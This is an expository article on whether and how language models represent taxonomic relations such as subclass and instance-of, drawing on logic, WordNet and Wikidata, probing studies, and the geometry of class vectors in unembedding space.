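# How Language Models Encode Taxonomic Relations: Subclass, Instance-of, Extension and Intension

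## Taxonomic relations, and what it takes to find one inside a model

A taxonomic relation places an individual or a kind under a broader kind, such as Ottawa under capital city or robin under bird. Biologists and librarians use these relations to organise their material, and people use them in everyday reasoning. For example, someone who learns that a strange animal is a bird can guess that it hatched from an egg. Large language models are neural networks that learn from text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. They readily complete "a robin is a kind of" with "bird", even without being explicitly taught a taxonomy. They could be repeating a memorised phrase, or using an internal state that tracks which things belong to which kinds and serves other purposes as well. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities, mostly in open models with up to about 14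 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are small compared with the largest commercial systems, so the results may not carry over.

There is more than one taxonomic relation to look for in a model, and English uses the same words for them. Consider the sentence "Babe Ruth was a baseball player, and a baseball player is an athlete." The first half relates an individual to a class he belongs to, which is the instance-of relation. The second half relates two classes, and it is true because everyone in the narrower class is also in the broader one. This is the subclass relation, which linguists call hypernymy. Athlete is the broader term, or hypernym, and baseball player is the narrower term, or hyponym. Together, the two halves imply that Babe Ruth was an athlete, which is another instance-of relation.

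The word "numerous" can be used to tell a class from an individual. "Women are numerous" makes sense as a remark about a class, as Miller and Hristea (2006) point out in *WordNet Nouns*, but "Rosa Parks is numerous" is nonsense. People who build databases of knowledge have had the same trouble with the phrase "is a". *What is-a is and isn't*, an article in the journal *Computer*, lists the common interpretations of the "is-a" link in semantic networks (graphs that join concepts by labelled links) and recommends splitting the link into its component meanings.

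### The logic of "is a"

We write x ∈ A for "x is an instance of A" and A ⊂ B for "A is a subclass of B". The subclass relation is transitive: robins are birds and birds are animals, so robins are animals. It is also asymmetric if we don't count a class as a subclass of itself. Robin is a subclass of bird, but bird is not a subclass of robin. The usual measures of similarity between two word vectors give the same number in both directions, so a model needs more than this kind of similarity to distinguish "a robin is a bird" from "a bird is a robin".

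Instance-of is not transitive. Fido is a dog and dog is a species, but Fido is not a species. (A contributor to a 2004 mailing-list thread, *Placing a comment on a relationship?!*, credits a version about Clyde the elephant to John Sowa.) The inference fails because the members of species are kinds of animal, and Fido is an individual animal. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) makes this precise using class order. A first-order class has no classes among its instances, a second-order class has only first-order classes as instances, and so on. The paper places the fifth-generation iPad Air at the first order, iPad (in the sense of a model of iPad) at the second, and model series at the third. An individual tablet can therefore be an iPad Air without being a model series.

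Instance-of does combine with subclass, however. If x ∈ A and A ⊂ B, then x ∈ B, and the same step can be repeated for each broader class. Babe Ruth is a baseball player, and therefore an athlete, and therefore a person. The conclusion is guaranteed when the chain has one instance-of link at the bottom and any number of subclass links above it, but not when it has a second instance-of link.

These chains are useful because of property inheritance, the inference that what holds of a class holds of its subclasses and members. The textbook section *Classes and Properties* states the rule that if all members of class c have value v for property p, then any individual of type c has value v for p. The rule covers only properties that members have individually, not properties of the class as a whole, such as women being numerous or dogs forming a species. Everyday generalisations also have exceptions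 (birds fly, but penguins don't), so a sensible reasoner treats much inheritance as a default that further facts can overturn. Behavioural experiments test property inheritance by giving a model a fact about a class and asking about one of its subclasses or members.

Part-of is a different relation, although it also places something smaller under something larger. The handle of a bat is part of the bat, but it is neither a kind of bat nor an instance of one. *The Semantic Perspective*, a chapter in an online textbook, treats part-whole inclusion as separate from class inclusion. The word "member" can refer to either class membership or part-of. Babe Ruth was a member of the New York Yankees in the part-of sense, because the team is a single thing and its players are parts of it. In Wikidata, a public database of facts, "member of sports team" falls under "member of", which falls under "affiliation",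 which falls under "part of", as *Classes and Properties* explains. A researcher who gathered examples by searching for the word "member" would mix two relations that follow different logic.

### Extension and intension

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, which is how we have treated classes so far. The extension of "bird" includes every robin and every ostrich. A concept also has an intension, the content that determines what it applies to. Researchers often approximate this content with a list of attributes, so a rough intension of "bird" might include having feathers and a beak.

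In the Port-Royal Logic of 1662, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole distinguished an idea's "comprehension", the attributes essential to it, from its extension, the things that have those attributes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* explains. Adding an attribute can only shrink the extension or leave it unchanged. Mammal, for example, has all the attributes of animal and some more, but only some of its members. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, builds on this pairing of attribute sets with member sets. One can therefore state that A is a subclass of B by saying either that all members of A are members of B or that all attributes of B are attributes of A. A model could in principle track one of these relations without the other.

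Rudolf Carnap gave the distinction its modern form in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). In his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes it, the semantic rules of a language are enough to fix a predicate's intension, which is a property, but its extension, which is a class, also depends on the facts. For example, knowing what "human" means isn't enough to tell whether Walter Scott was one. The philosopher David Lewis credited Carnap with the plan of treating an intension as a mathematical function that takes a way the world might be and returns an extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intensional Logic* lists Mill's "connotation" and "denotation" and Frege's *Sinn* and *Bedeutung* as other names for essentially the same pair.

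Two concepts with the same intension must have the same extension, but two concepts with the same extension can differ in intension. The standard example comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which describes "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". If every animal with one organ also has the other, no list of members can separate the two concepts. Yet an animal with a heart and no kidney can be described without contradiction, and in a world that contained one, the two functions would return different sets. The pair also shows why "more attributes, fewer members" needs its qualification, since adding "has a kidney" to the definition of "creature with a heart" would remove no members if the two organs always occur together.

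Quine saw little need to treat intensions as objects, and thought that a theory of meaning could rely on synonymy and drop "obscure intermediary entities". We can study a language model without settling that question, but his doubt is a good reason to be careful with labels. When an experimenter compares attributes with members, the attribute list is a stand-in for an intension, and someone chose which attributes to include.

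Extension and intension are also hard to separate in experiments, because concepts that differ in attributes nearly always differ in members too. An internal state that separates bird from fish could therefore reflect the members, the attributes, or just the contexts in which the two words appear. Distinguishing these possibilities requires coextensive pairs, or some design that varies attributes and members independently.

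### WordNet and Wikidata as yardsticks

To score a model on taxonomic relations, a researcher needs a list of true ones, and WordNet is one obvious source. It is a lexical database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, or synsets, and links each noun synset to its hypernyms. Early versions used the same link for subclasses ("a heroine is a woman") and instances ("Rosa Parks is a woman"). For version 2.1, Miller and Hristea manually reviewed 24,073 synsets containing candidate nouns and tagged 7,671 as instances. The symbol @ still links a class to its hypernym (peach to drupe), and a new symbol, @i, links an instance to its class (Berlin to city). The Global WordNet Association also documents hypernymy and instance hyponymy as separate relations, and gives Manchester as an example of an instance of city.

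WordNet's instance tags rest on judgement. The two taggers marked a noun as an instance when they knew of a unique referent, so Beethoven the composer is an instance, but in "she loved to listen to Beethoven" the same word names a class of compositions. They disagreed about the Bible and settled on calling it a class because it has hyponyms such as the Vulgate and the King James. They also treated languages as classes, because they considered only speech acts to be instances. Miller and Hristea also held that an instance of an instance is meaningless and gave the tag only to proper nouns. WordNet therefore can't record that dog is an instance of species, which is the second premise of the Fido puzzle, so the puzzle can't arise there.

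Wikidata can represent it, since its classes can be instances of other classes. Wikidata is also far larger, with 110 million items in July 2024, and anyone can edit it. Editors record instance-of with the property P31 and subclass with P279, and the description in Wikidata's *subclass of (P279)* includes a warning against confusing the two. Part-of has a separate property, described in Wikidata's *part of (P361)*.

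The warning has not worked very well. Wikidata has no formal definition of either property, only general agreement about what they should mean, and Patel-Schneider and Doğan found resulting errors throughout the database. In June 2024, human did not qualify as a first-order class, partly because Wikidata listed several humans as instances of themselves. A class with a fixed order cannot be both an instance and a subclass of the same class, but earlier counts they cite found 15,177 such cases in early 2016 and more than two million about five years later, concentrated in biology. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) describes a typical mistake in which chemical element was a subclass of concrete object, although mercury, an instance of chemical element, is a class of concrete objects and not an object.

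Babe Ruth raises a different problem, which comes from Wikidata's policy rather than an error. Its editors make a person an instance of human and record the profession under a separate property, occupation. The tutorial *Instances and Classes* gives the example of George Lucas, a film director whose instance-of (P31) value is human. If Babe Ruth's entry follows the same convention, a search that takes one instance-of step and then climbs the subclass links will never reach athlete. These problems do little harm to a study of a few hundred pairs that someone has checked by eye, but they could do real harm to one that harvests thousands. The risk is greatest if the study is about the difference between instance-of and subclass, because the errors then affect the distinction being tested.

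### Where to look inside a model

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current position and, in most language models, the earlier ones, and adds it to what is already there:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

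The running vector h at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of h, usually rescaled, with an unembedding vector u(w) for every token w in its vocabulary. A high score h · u(w) makes w a likely next token. A systematic relation between "bird" and "robin" might therefore appear in at least two places. It might appear in the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, or among the unembedding vectors, which are the same for every text.

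A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label they choose. For the subclass relation, the input h might combine the activations for two words, and the label might be whether the first is a kind of the second. The probe learns a weight vector v and a constant b, and predicts yes when v · h + b is above zero. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful enough decoder could compute the answer itself, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence about what the model encodes.

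A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. For any one input, nearly all the weights are zero. Each unit is called a latent, or often a feature, and researchers work out afterwards what it responds to, for instance by reading the texts that activate it. A latent that activated for robins, ostriches and penguins but not for bats would be a candidate for the concept "bird".

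Both methods only read activations, whereas an intervention changes them during a run, for example by adding a direction or copying in a vector from another text. The researcher then checks whether the output changes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses an early example from Alec Radford and colleagues, who found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network produced negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

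### Readable, used for answering, used for inference

Evidence about taxonomic relations comes in three grades. A relation is readable if an outside method can recover it from activations, whether or not the model uses it. To show this, a probe has to classify word pairs that were not in its training data clearly better than chance. It should also reject the same pairs in reverse order, because otherwise it may have learned only that a word like "bird" is a general term.

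A probe's good score can still come more from the data than from the model. Li and colleagues call an internal representation "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the same information from the raw input. This condition is not easy to meet, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of things like gender and the link between countries and capitals. They also suggest a check, adapted from earlier work on probes by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which a random function replaces the part of the network below the probe. If a probe can recover the relation just as well from the random function's output, there is little reason to think the network learned it.

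A relation may pass these checks even though the model doesn't use it. Li and colleagues imagine an activation vector with two parts, where the first holds the information and the rest of the network uses only the second. A probe could score perfectly on the first part, but erasing the information would not change the output.

A model uses an encoded relation for answering if intervening on the encoding changes what the model states about that relation. Suppose a researcher edits the activations at "Babe Ruth" so that they mark him as a painter instead of a baseball player. The model should then complete "by profession, Babe Ruth was a" with "painter". It should still give his birthplace correctly, and a random edit of the same size should not have the same effect.

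That would be evidence of use, though of a narrow kind. Li and colleagues consider an internal representation uninteresting when the output already contains the same information, because the task then almost forces the network to have it. A prompt that asks for a class is such a task. Near the last layer, the residual stream has to favour the token "painter" for the model to output that word, so an edit there may only insert the answer.

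A model uses a relation for inference if intervening on the relation changes a further conclusion that depends on the class. Li and colleagues' definition of a causal representation allows for this test, because the experimenter chooses which aspect of the output the internal state should control. In Radford's case, that aspect was sentiment. For a taxonomic relation, it could be the class name or something that follows from the class without mentioning it.

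A convincing experiment might use a prompt with an invented rule, that every baseball player has received a blue card and no painter has, followed by the question of whether Babe Ruth has received one. The rule is invented because a model may have memorized true facts about Babe Ruth and have no need to infer them. The model should answer yes without intervention, and no when its internal representation of Babe Ruth is edited to change his class from baseball player to painter. If the rule gives the cards to painters instead, the same edit should change the answer from no to yes. If it doesn't, the edit may just make "no" more likely. The edit must also change only his class. Replacing the whole vector for Babe Ruth with the one for Picasso would change the answer too, but it would only show that the model represents whom the question is about.

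Failed edits are harder to interpret than successful ones. Several layers may read from and write to the same information in the residual stream, and Li and colleagues caution that an effective intervention may have to change more than one of them. An edit at a single layer can therefore leave the answer unchanged even though the model relies on the relation. An edit that doesn't change the stated class might still affect inference, since a model might use one mechanism to name a class and another to reason from it. Successful edits may not generalize. Li and colleagues suspect that the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a representation that operates in some contexts and not in others. If so, an edit that works on "Babe Ruth was a" could fail on the same question in a longer passage.

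## Linear probes for the subclass relation

One way to look for the subclass relation is to give a model two words, record its activations, and train a linear probe to predict the relation between the words from those activations. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, did this with three open models: Pythia-70M (70 million parameters, 6 layers), GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers), and Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters, 32 layers).

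Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy, and gave a fifth label to 1,000 random pairs with none of these relations. A hypernym pair joins a word to a broader one (dog and animal), and a hyponym pair joins a word to a narrower one (dog and beagle). They kept only lowercase words, which removes nearly all proper names and therefore WordNet's instances. The study therefore covers how classes relate to broader classes, but doesn't cover individuals like Babe Ruth.

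Diera and Scherp trained on four fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest, with no word in both sets. They call this a lemma-disjoint split, where a lemma is the dictionary form of a word. They made 15,000 inputs by placing each pair in three short template sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", which link the two words without naming the relation. None of the templates prompts the model to name a class, so a good score is less likely to come from a class name that the model is about to output.

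At every layer, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in the sentence, including the template words, into one vector h. The probe was a logistic regression, which gives each label r a score and picks the label with the highest:

score(r) = v(r) · h + b(r)

Random guessing among five equally common labels would give an accuracy of 0.2. At the best layer, accuracy on hypernym pairs was 0.54 for Pythia, 0.56 for GPT-2 and 0.75 for Llama. On hyponym pairs it was 0.58, 0.64 and 0.84. These figures slightly overstate the probes' accuracy, because Diera and Scherp picked the best layer by its score on the test pairs. But the averages over all layers are also far above chance, at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.66 for hypernymy and 0.55, 0.59 and 0.80 for hyponymy.

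The probes depend on the wording of the sentence. When Diera and Scherp tested Llama's probes on a new template, "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over layers and relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47. On the bare pair "A B", it fell to 0.55. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on the new template and fell to 0.74 on the bare pair. They conclude that the information is still present but the probe's weights no longer fit it well. That is plausible, though the best of 32 layers is likely to score well even when most of the others score badly.

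It's hard to say where in the network the relation is most readable. Diera and Scherp summarise each model's profile by a centre of mass, which averages the layer numbers l weighted by the accuracy a(l) at each layer:

centre of mass = Σ l · a(l) / Σ a(l)

The probes seem to have done about equally well across layers. For hypernymy and hyponymy, the best layer beat the average layer by only 0.03 to 0.09, and its position varied between models, with wide margins of error. The paper concludes that most of the signal sits in the middle layers, because the centre of mass fell near the middle of the network for every relation and model. But a probe that did equally well at every layer would also have its centre of mass exactly in the middle. Within each layer, probes on the full residual stream generally did better than probes on the separate outputs of the attention step (which brings in information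 from earlier tokens) or the MLP step (which processes each position on its own).

### Swapping the two words

A model that encodes the subclass relation should also represent which of the two words is broader. To test this, Diera and Scherp swapped the words in each hypernym, hyponym and random pair. They relabeled reversed hypernym pairs as hyponym pairs and vice versa, and left the label of random pairs unchanged. The table gives accuracy for the original order, then the reversed order.

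| Original label | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
| Random | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Accuracy dropped by 0.07 to 0.09 on hypernym pairs and by 0.24 to 0.29 on hyponym pairs. The original-order scores are higher than in the main experiment, probably because the probe chose from three labels instead of five.

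Even the larger drops leave good evidence that order is readable. A probe that ignored order would give a pair the same label both ways round, so it could be right in at most one order. Llama's probe scored 0.88 on hypernym pairs in their original order, so if it had ignored order, it could have scored at most 0.12 after the swap, but it scored 0.81. For GPT-2's hyponym pairs, the limit would be 0.26, and the probe scored 0.45. The original and reversed scores may come from different layers, but that is unlikely to account for gaps this large.

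This result is more impressive because the probe's input is an average of the word vectors. If each word had a fixed vector, "The word dog relates to animal" and "The word animal relates to dog" would have the same average, and no probe could distinguish them. The information about order must therefore come from the model's layers, which change a word's vector depending on its position and the words before it.

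The difference between the two kinds of pair is harder to interpret, partly because Diera and Scherp's two examples of hypernymy run in opposite directions. They put the broader word second when they introduce the data (dog → animal), but first when they describe the reversal test ("The word animal relates to dog"). One of these is presumably a slip. The finding that order is readable doesn't depend on which, but we can't tell from the paper which order the swap affected less. It is therefore unclear what bias Diera and Scherp have found when they conclude that the models are biased in "favoring hypernymy over hyponymy".

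The asymmetry may also come from the data. If the two sets contained the same sorts of pairs in opposite orders, a reversed hypernym pair would look like an ordinary hyponym pair, and the probe should do about as well on it. The drops suggest that the sets differ in some other way. For example, pairing random words with broader ones could produce a different mix of common and rare words from pairing them with narrower ones. A probe that tended to predict "hyponym" for unfamiliar pairs would then do well on reversed hypernym pairs and badly on reversed hyponym pairs, as these probes did. Training on every pair in both orders would remove the problem.

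### What else the probe could have learned

Researchers who built earlier hypernym detectors from word vectors found that a classifier can score well without learning the relation. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a training set in which (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) are all marked as true. The classifier may learn that "animal" is a typical hypernym and accept any pair that ends in it, including (chair, animal). Levy and colleagues named this effect lexical memorisation in 2015. To prevent it, they gave the training and test sets separate vocabularies, as Diera and Scherp's lemma-disjoint split does. Llama's 0.75 on hypernym pairs therefore can't come from memorising that "animal" was usually the broader word.

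A classifier could still succeed on words it has never seen by using information about each word separately. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers learn which regions of the vector space contain typical hypernyms. In one benchmark, "device" was in the training set and "appliance" was in the test set. The two words have similar vectors, so a classifier that has learned to treat "device" as a typical hypernym will treat "appliance" as one too. The paper also cites work by Roller and Erk, who found that some classifiers pick up how often each word separately fills the slots of phrases like "animals such as dogs". "Animal" often comes before "such as", and "dog" often comes after it.

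The same shortcut is available to a probe on a transformer. Suppose that the activations record how general each word is, as a number g. A linear probe could then compute

score = g(second word) − g(first word)

and take a positive score to mean that the second word is the hypernym. This would work on new words, so a lemma-disjoint split doesn't rule it out. The reversal test doesn't rule it out either, because swapping the words just flips the sign. Nor is g an exotic quantity. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) trained probes to predict the depth of single words in WordNet's hypernym tree, where "animal" is near the top and "beagle" is a long way down.

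Generality alone wouldn't separate hypernym pairs from random ones, since one word in a random pair is often more general than the other. Llama's probe correctly labelled 93% of the random pairs at its best layer, so it must also have used information about whether the two words are related. But relatedness and generality together don't establish the subclass relation. Robin and fish are related, and fish is the more general word, but a robin is not a fish. None of Diera and Scherp's five labels covers such pairs, so a probe that detected only relatedness and generality could score very well.

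A standard way to test what a probe has learned by itself is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced in a study of parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, one of 45, and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Nothing about a word makes its random tag correct, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined the selectivity of a probe as

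selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a language model that came before BERT, tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could have memorised almost any tagging. Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a way to judge a probe.

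Diera and Scherp report no control task, but one of this kind would have added little. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words that were in the training set. A lemma-disjoint split has no such words in its test set, so the control score would be at chance by design. The split already answers the objection that the probe memorised words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks more generally, arguing that the ideal model for one just memorises the training words and guesses the most common tag for new ones. Such a task doesn't much resemble language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

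A more useful control would preserve the suspected shortcut and break everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control for probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Earlier and later states differed in how often this worked, so a probe could have scored well from a state's position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on true labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

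For hypernymy, one could shuffle the partners so that robin goes with fish and trout with bird. Each word would keep its generality and its place in the sentence, and only the relation would change. If a probe could distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones when both words were new to it, that would be much stronger evidence that the activations encode the subclass relation itself. Diera and Scherp didn't run this test or report a probe given only one of the two words. They also edited sparse autoencoder latents, but measured the effect on the probe's labels, not on the model's output. Their results therefore show that a probe can read something closely tied to the subclass relation from the activations, but not whether the models use it.

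### Earlier studies of BERT

An older study of BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in missing words, does use shuffled partners. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) took true pairs, such as skyscraper and building, and made false ones by choosing a wrong hypernym from the same broad group (animals, plants or objects). They put each word in a sentence from Wikipedia and trained a small network with one hidden layer on the two resulting vectors. Half of the pairs were true, so chance accuracy was 50%.

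When the test used new hyponyms with familiar hypernyms, the probe reached 92.8%. When both words were new, it fell to 58.5%, almost the same as a probe on word vectors that don't depend on context (58.2%). Ravichander and colleagues also trained a probe that saw only the hypernym, and it stayed near chance in both tests, so the high score didn't come from learning which words are typical hypernyms. More likely, the probe learned to recognize each familiar category separately, for example by learning what words for birds have in common. That would work for a new bird but not for a new category.

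Ravichander and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors contain no systematic hypernymy function that this kind of probe can find. Their evidence is weaker than it appears, because their pairs came from only nine categories. They held out a third of the data at a time, so in the harder test the probe would have had to learn the general relation from about six hypernyms. Diera and Scherp's probes trained on far more varied data, which may partly explain why they did better on new words. Their false pairs were also easier, so the two results can't be compared directly.

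BERT was also unreliable when Ravichander and colleagues gave it 576 prompts such as "A robin is a" and had it choose among the nine categories. It was right 67.5% of the time in the singular and 44.1% in the plural ("Robins are"), and right in both forms for only 36.6% of the words. In the plural, its top choice for cars was "trees". For pairs that appear on Wikipedia in the exact form "x is a y", accuracy was 78.3%, which suggests that BERT was partly recalling phrases. *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) also found that BERT's knowledge was limited for uncommon hyponyms and hypernyms.

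*Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, 2021) studied whole networks of concepts instead of single pairs. It used a probe to reconstruct a graph of related concepts from nine models and compared it with WordNet. All nine encoded some of the graph, with errors, and models with different designs made different kinds of error. The nine included plain word embeddings, so at least some of this structure doesn't require a transformer. It may come from which words occur together in text, which is how *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains hierarchical structure in language models.

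### Distances in the WordNet tree

A probe can also look for the shape of the whole taxonomy. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, defined the distance between two nouns as the number of hypernym links on the shortest path between them in WordNet. They then trained a linear map B to project the activations into a space of 200 dimensions, where squared distances should match the WordNet distances:

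‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here h(i) is the activation vector for noun i, and d(i, j) is the number of links between nouns i and j. The data covered 35,352 nouns, and the score was the correlation between true and predicted distances for nouns not used to train the probe.

The best layer of Pythia-70M scored 0.12, and scores rose steadily with size to 0.29 for Pythia-1.4B. Llama 2 reached 0.42 with 7 billion parameters and did no better with 13 billion. Each model scored highest in its middle layers. This is a clearer peak than Diera and Scherp found, and it suggests that the models build some of the tree's structure as they process a word, instead of just passing it on from the first layer.

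The lowest scores may have little to do with meaning. Orhan and colleagues ran the same test on speech models and noticed that "dog" and "hunting dog" are close together in WordNet and also share a word, so a model could place them together by sound alone. Speech models trained only on music still scored 0.07 to 0.08, and one trained on French scored 0.13 on the English nouns. Pythia-70M's 0.12 is no better than the French model's score, and the nouns share words in text too. The Llama 2 scores are well above those of these speech models.

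Orhan and colleagues used only nouns because a probe on mixed parts of speech can score well just by telling nouns from verbs. The same concern applies to Diera and Scherp's data, which was 66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives. WordNet doesn't arrange adjectives under hypernyms, so the adjective pairs presumably had other labels, and a probe could have ruled out hypernymy whenever it detected an adjective. That might have raised the scores in the five-way test, though it wouldn't help a probe decide which of two nouns is broader.

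Distance has its own limitation because it is the same in both directions. Two links could separate a word from its hypernym's hypernym, or two hyponyms of the same word from each other. Orhan and colleagues also question whether exact distances are the right target, since a model has less need to place "dog" precisely relative to "river" than relative to "cat". Their second probe, which had to recover only which nouns are linked, was better than the first at finding each noun's neighbours.

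Pythia's developers published copies of the models from throughout training, so Orhan and colleagues could also see when this structure appears. In a Pythia model of about a billion parameters, the score rose more slowly at first than in a speech model, but it kept rising after the speech model's score had levelled off. Orhan and colleagues found that the size of a class didn't predict when it emerged, and that the main groups of mammals emerged no earlier than the groups within carnivores. If these models do learn something like WordNet's tree, they don't seem to learn it from the top down. Earlier mathematical work on simplified networks had predicted that broad classes would become distinct before narrow ones, with primates separating from carnivores before dogs separated from cats.

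## The geometry of class hierarchies in word vectors

Unlike the activations used in probing, unembedding vectors don't depend on the input text, so we can compare the vectors for "robin", "eagle" and "trout" without putting the words in a sentence. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) works out how these vectors should be arranged if the subclass relation has a simple geometric form, and tests the prediction on hundreds of WordNet classes.

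They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the informal idea that a language model represents each concept as a direction in its vector space. Earlier work by some of the same researchers made this precise for concepts with a natural opposite. The direction for male versus female, for example, is roughly the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", which should be parallel to the difference between "king" and "queen". Many concepts have no such word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example. Being an animal is another, since no word differs from "dog" only in not naming an animal.

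### From a direction to a class vector

Let h be the model's final state for some text, and u(y) the unembedding vector for token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h · u(y)), so the log odds between two tokens are

log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = h · (u(y₁) − u(y₀))

If we add a vector c to h, the log odds change by c · (u(y₁) − u(y₀)), whatever the text was.

Park and colleagues set three conditions for a vector c(animal) to represent the concept animal. Adding it to h should make animal words more likely. It shouldn't affect whether the next word is French or English, because a word's language can vary freely whether or not the word names an animal. They call two concepts that can vary freely like this causally separable. Adding the vector also shouldn't change the odds between one animal and another. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", the vector would represent some mixture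 of animal and dog.

This last requirement does most of the work. "Dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with c(animal), and so must any other two animal words. The same argument applies to any two words that don't name animals, and Park and colleagues choose the origin of the space so that their shared value is zero:

c(animal) · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it isn't

Here b is a positive number, and g(y) is u(y) in a new set of coordinates. A trained model should satisfy the rule only approximately, with values scattered around b and 0. Park and colleagues also set the squared length of c(animal) to b. The earlier theory gave each concept only a direction, but subtracting one class from another also requires their lengths.

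The coordinates matter because we can stretch or skew the space of unembedding vectors with any invertible matrix, and if we apply the matching inverse to h, every score h · u(y) stays the same. The model's behaviour doesn't change, but the angles between the unembedding vectors do. A claim that two concepts are at right angles therefore has no meaning until we choose a way to measure angles. Park and colleagues use a causal inner product, which is a choice that puts causally separable concepts at right angles, such as male–female and French–English. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

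g(y) = Cov(u)^(−1/2) · (u(y) − mean(u))

Whitening moves the average vector to zero and rescales the space so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction.

### Why a narrower class adds a refinement

Now compare mammal with animal. By the rule above, the difference c(mammal) − c(animal) has one dot product with all mammals, a lower one with all other animals, and zero with everything else. It represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. Adding c(animal) must not affect any contrast among animals, and under the causal inner product this means that the two vectors are at right angles:

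c(animal) · (c(mammal) − c(animal)) = 0

The vector for mammal is therefore the vector for animal plus a refinement at right angles to it. The same applies at each level, so c(dog) is c(animal) plus one refinement for mammal and another for dog, all at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, each narrower class has a longer vector than the class above it. The relation between the vectors is asymmetric, as the subclass relation should be, because the refinement is at right angles to the broader class's vector but not to the narrower one's.

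Sibling classes share their parent's component, so mammal and bird should have fairly similar vectors. The difference between them should be at right angles to c(animal), because switching from mammal to bird doesn't change whether the word names an animal.

Park and colleagues also argue that sibling classes form a simplex, which generalizes the line segment, triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. Suppose the siblings are mammal, bird and fish, and the model can give them any combination of probabilities. It must then be able to make fish more likely while keeping the ratio of mammal to bird fixed. If the three class vectors lay on a line, no movement along that line could do this. If they form a triangle, the model can move h towards the fish corner, at right angles to the side that joins mammal and bird. Each additional sibling needs a new dimension for the same reason,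 so k siblings form a simplex with k corners.

### Tests on WordNet nouns and verbs

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma 2B, an open model with two billion parameters, a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They repeated the noun tests on Llama 3 8B and got similar results. For each WordNet synset, they gathered all the words below it, so the set for animal includes "dog" and "eel". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept only the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes.

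To estimate a class vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the words in the class have a high average and a small spread. If m is the average of g(y) over the class and Σ is the covariance matrix of those vectors, then

c = (d · m) d, where d is the unit vector in the direction of Σ⁻¹m

Most classes have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so the method uses a standard correction, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, to stabilise the covariance matrix Σ. The resulting vector is similar to the plain average m, but members of the class vary less along it than along m.

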